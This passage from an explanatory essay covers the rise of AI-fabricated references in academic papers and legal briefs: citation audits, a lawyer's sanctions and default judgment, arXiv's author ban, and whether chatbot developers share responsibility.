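They estimate that these four collections contain 146,932 non-existent references for 2025. They call this conservative, partly because the program checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors would pass. The total is inferred rather than counted from individual fakes. This assumes that the failure rate would otherwise have stayed at its old level, which is plausible because it was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, and that the trend up to August continued until December.

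Most of the affected papers contained only a small proportion of unmatched references. Papers with at least half their references unmatched became only slightly more common, except on SSRN, where their share rose by about 2 percentage points. The problem therefore extends beyond a few papers that a chatbot wrote from start to finish.

Topaz and colleagues instead looked for individual fakes, in a study published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that they found 4,046 among 97.1 million references, spread over 2,810 papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains that a program fetched the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with what the paper had cited. If the two didn't match, the program searched four databases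 for the cited work and classed the reference as fabricated only if none of them had it.

In 2023, about 1 in 2,828 papers contained at least one such reference. The share had risen to 1 in 458 by 2025 and to 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about ten times the 2023 level. The program's precision was 91%, so roughly one in eleven of the references it flagged may have been a false alarm.

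The two audits' estimates of how common fabricated references are differ by a factor of about twenty. In late 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 biomedical papers. With about 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 27 per 10,000 for PubMed Central in August 2025.

Part of the gap probably comes from which references each audit could examine. Topaz and colleagues checked only references that had an identifier, and invented references often lack one. Zhao and colleagues included references without identifiers, but some of their excess could be real works that the databases missed. The evidence that fabricated references have become more common is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many there are.

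A later audit by Topaz's team found a similar rise outside medicine. Columbia Nursing's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that about 1 in 1,600 science and engineering papers contained an apparently fabricated reference in 2023, and 1 in 435 did in early 2026. Of the 619 affected papers, 27 contained more than a third of the fakes. Two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated.

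### Can we blame AI for the increase?

None of these audits can show that a chatbot wrote a particular reference. Topaz told 林 that the *Lancet* study established the problem but not its cause. He and his colleagues also point to paper mills, which sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts, and to changes in which journals the archive includes. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) suggests that authors' own mistakes may also explain some of the fakes in the science and engineering audit.

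The timing suggests a link to chatbots but does not fit exactly. Topaz and colleagues note that chatbots became widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and that papers take 100 to 200 days to publish, so they would expect AI-assisted papers to appear from mid-2024. But 200 days from early 2023 is still in 2023, so their explanation works only if many authors took another year or so to start using chatbots in this way. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the steep rise from mid-2024 may instead reflect newer AI tools that search for sources and assemble citations.

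They also provide the most direct evidence of a link to AI. Papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI use had more unmatched references, and so did fields where such wording was more common, with a correlation of 0.44 across subfields. Some of this could arise because hurried authors both use chatbots and neglect their references. AI is still the best explanation for most of the increase, which appeared in all four collections after chatbots spread. The involvement of paper mills wouldn't rule out AI, because they may use chatbots too.

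### Bad faith in the person who didn't check

Courts can judge the person who filed a chatbot's output, so they haven't needed to decide whether the chatbot can lie. In the case before Failla, the lawyer Steven Feldman represented a company accused of trademark infringement. In June 2025, a lawyer for another defendant told him that his brief cited cases that didn't exist and attributed quotations to real cases that didn't contain them.

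The court ordered him to explain himself. His response contained a quotation that appeared to come from the ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* but came from an article about it. While waiting for a hearing, he filed the document with the Himmelstein citation. In February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits of its defence. She left the amount of damages to be decided later.

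To impose these sanctions, Failla had to find that Feldman had acted in bad faith, but not that he knew the cases were invented. She found that he either knew or "consciously avoided learning" that his citations were no good. In law, conscious avoidance means being aware that a fact is very probably true but taking care not to confirm it. A court can therefore find bad faith in a lawyer who had good reason to suspect that a case was invented and cited it anyway, even if nobody set out to invent it.

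Feldman had a duty to check his citations, wherever they came from. Federal court rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file anything, and an earlier appeal ruling, *Park v. Kim*, held that this at least includes reading the cases they cite. Failla wrote that she objected to Feldman's flawed research methods, his refusal to verify his work and his unwillingness to be open about what he had done, but not to AI as such.

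In setting the penalty, Failla considered not only the number of false citations but also whether Feldman had acted in bad faith, how much harm he had caused, whether his conduct was part of a pattern, whether he had corrected it and whether he was likely to repeat it. All five of these other factors counted against him. A lawyer who filed one false citation by mistake and withdrew it at once would fare much better on most of them.

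The client suffered the heaviest consequence, though it presumably did not know that the cases were false. Failla relied on an old rule that a lawyer's acts bind the client. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026), a post on a law blog, suggests that the client could now sue the lawyer for malpractice. Such a suit might recover some of its losses.

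### Publishers' penalties

In research, the penalties fall on authors. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section of the preprint server arXiv, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. His examples included hallucinated references and a chatbot's comments to the user left in the text, 404 Media reported.

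Tay says that after the ban, arXiv will accept an author's work only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted it. The server's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, describes a more flexible policy in CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement, and some will have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers, before the restriction ends. All co-authors who agreed to be listed normally share responsibility. When a paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv lets the collaboration identify and discipline the person responsible.

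Dietterich justified the ban by saying that when authors haven't checked the output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". His argument is about the authors, so it doesn't make the mistake of treating a model like a lying witness. If a paper cites something that doesn't exist, its authors can't have read it. But a single fabricated reference isn't enough to justify distrusting the whole paper. Topaz had checked his commentary with some care, and a fabricated reference still got through. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. One fabricated reference is a good reason to examine the rest of a paper closely, but a dozen would be much stronger evidence that nobody had checked it.

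Topaz draws a similar distinction. Columbia Nursing quotes him as saying that editors shouldn't treat a paper with one unverifiable reference the same way as a paper with five or more.

Enforcement is patchy. Times Higher Education reported in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that specialists in research integrity welcomed arXiv's policy but doubted it could be enforced at scale. Zhao and colleagues estimated that, before the ban, 78.8% of the non-existent references in submissions to arXiv got past its moderators. In October, Gault (2026) reported that arXiv had begun to limit submissions, which had doubled in two years.

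Journals also miss most of these references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints to publication and found that 85.3% of the unmatched references remained in the published versions. According to the University of Eastern Finland, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit.

Researchers whom journals do catch can face serious consequences. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* describes a study of China's space industry with errors in 17 of its roughly 40 references. The journal retracted the study, and the researcher received a three-year publishing ban. In Hong Kong, a retracted paper on birth rates cited works that an AI tool had invented. 李 and 梅 report that its corresponding author, a professor, gave up his post as associate dean, and that the university said the first author, a doctoral student, would face its disciplinary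 procedures.

Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review. A program could catch many fabricated references with less work than asking reviewers to look up every title. But in the science and engineering audit, experts did not confirm the flag for about one in seven of the flagged references they reviewed. An editor should therefore check each flagged reference before accusing an author.

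### Do developers share responsibility?

None of these rulings and rules penalises the company that built the chatbot. Developers could reasonably be held partly responsible, because they have known about the problem for years and control much of what makes a false reference likely. They decide how training rewards guesses, whether the model looks up a source before citing it, and whether the user can tell a reference the model found from one it recalled.

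Some remedies already exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch nearly eliminated dead links by letting models test them, and Tay explains that academic search tools can use ordinary code to reject any reference that didn't come from their search results. A company that sells a research chatbot without such a check has chosen to leave it out, even though it didn't intend any particular error. We hold manufacturers responsible for careless design even when they didn't want anyone to get hurt.

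The main counterargument is that users are better placed to prevent the harm. They know what is at stake and can open the source, while a developer doesn't know whether an answer will settle a bet or go into a court filing. Developers also tell users to verify what their models write. An automatic check that a paper exists doesn't show that the paper supports the claim, so somebody still has to read it. Lawyers would also have less reason to check if they could pass the blame to their software. Feldman tried something like this when he told the other defendant's lawyer that his research tools "did not flag the inaccuracies".

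This is a convincing reason not to excuse the author, but it doesn't excuse the developer, because the two are responsible for different things. An author vouches to readers for each reference in a paper, and can't hand that job to a company that has never seen the paper. A developer is responsible for how often its product invents references and for how clearly the product shows users which ones it hasn't looked up. A general warning that the model can make mistakes does little to help users identify those references, because it appears beside true and false ones alike.

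Reducing the error rate may not reduce the number of errors that users miss, because users may check less as a model improves. Suppose 10% of a model's references are bad and users catch 90% of those. Then 1% of all its references are bad and go unnoticed. If a better model gets only 2% wrong, but its users have relaxed and catch only 40% of the bad ones, that share rises to 1.2%. A developer could counter this by marking each reference that the model wrote from memory, so that users know which ones to check even when errors are rare.
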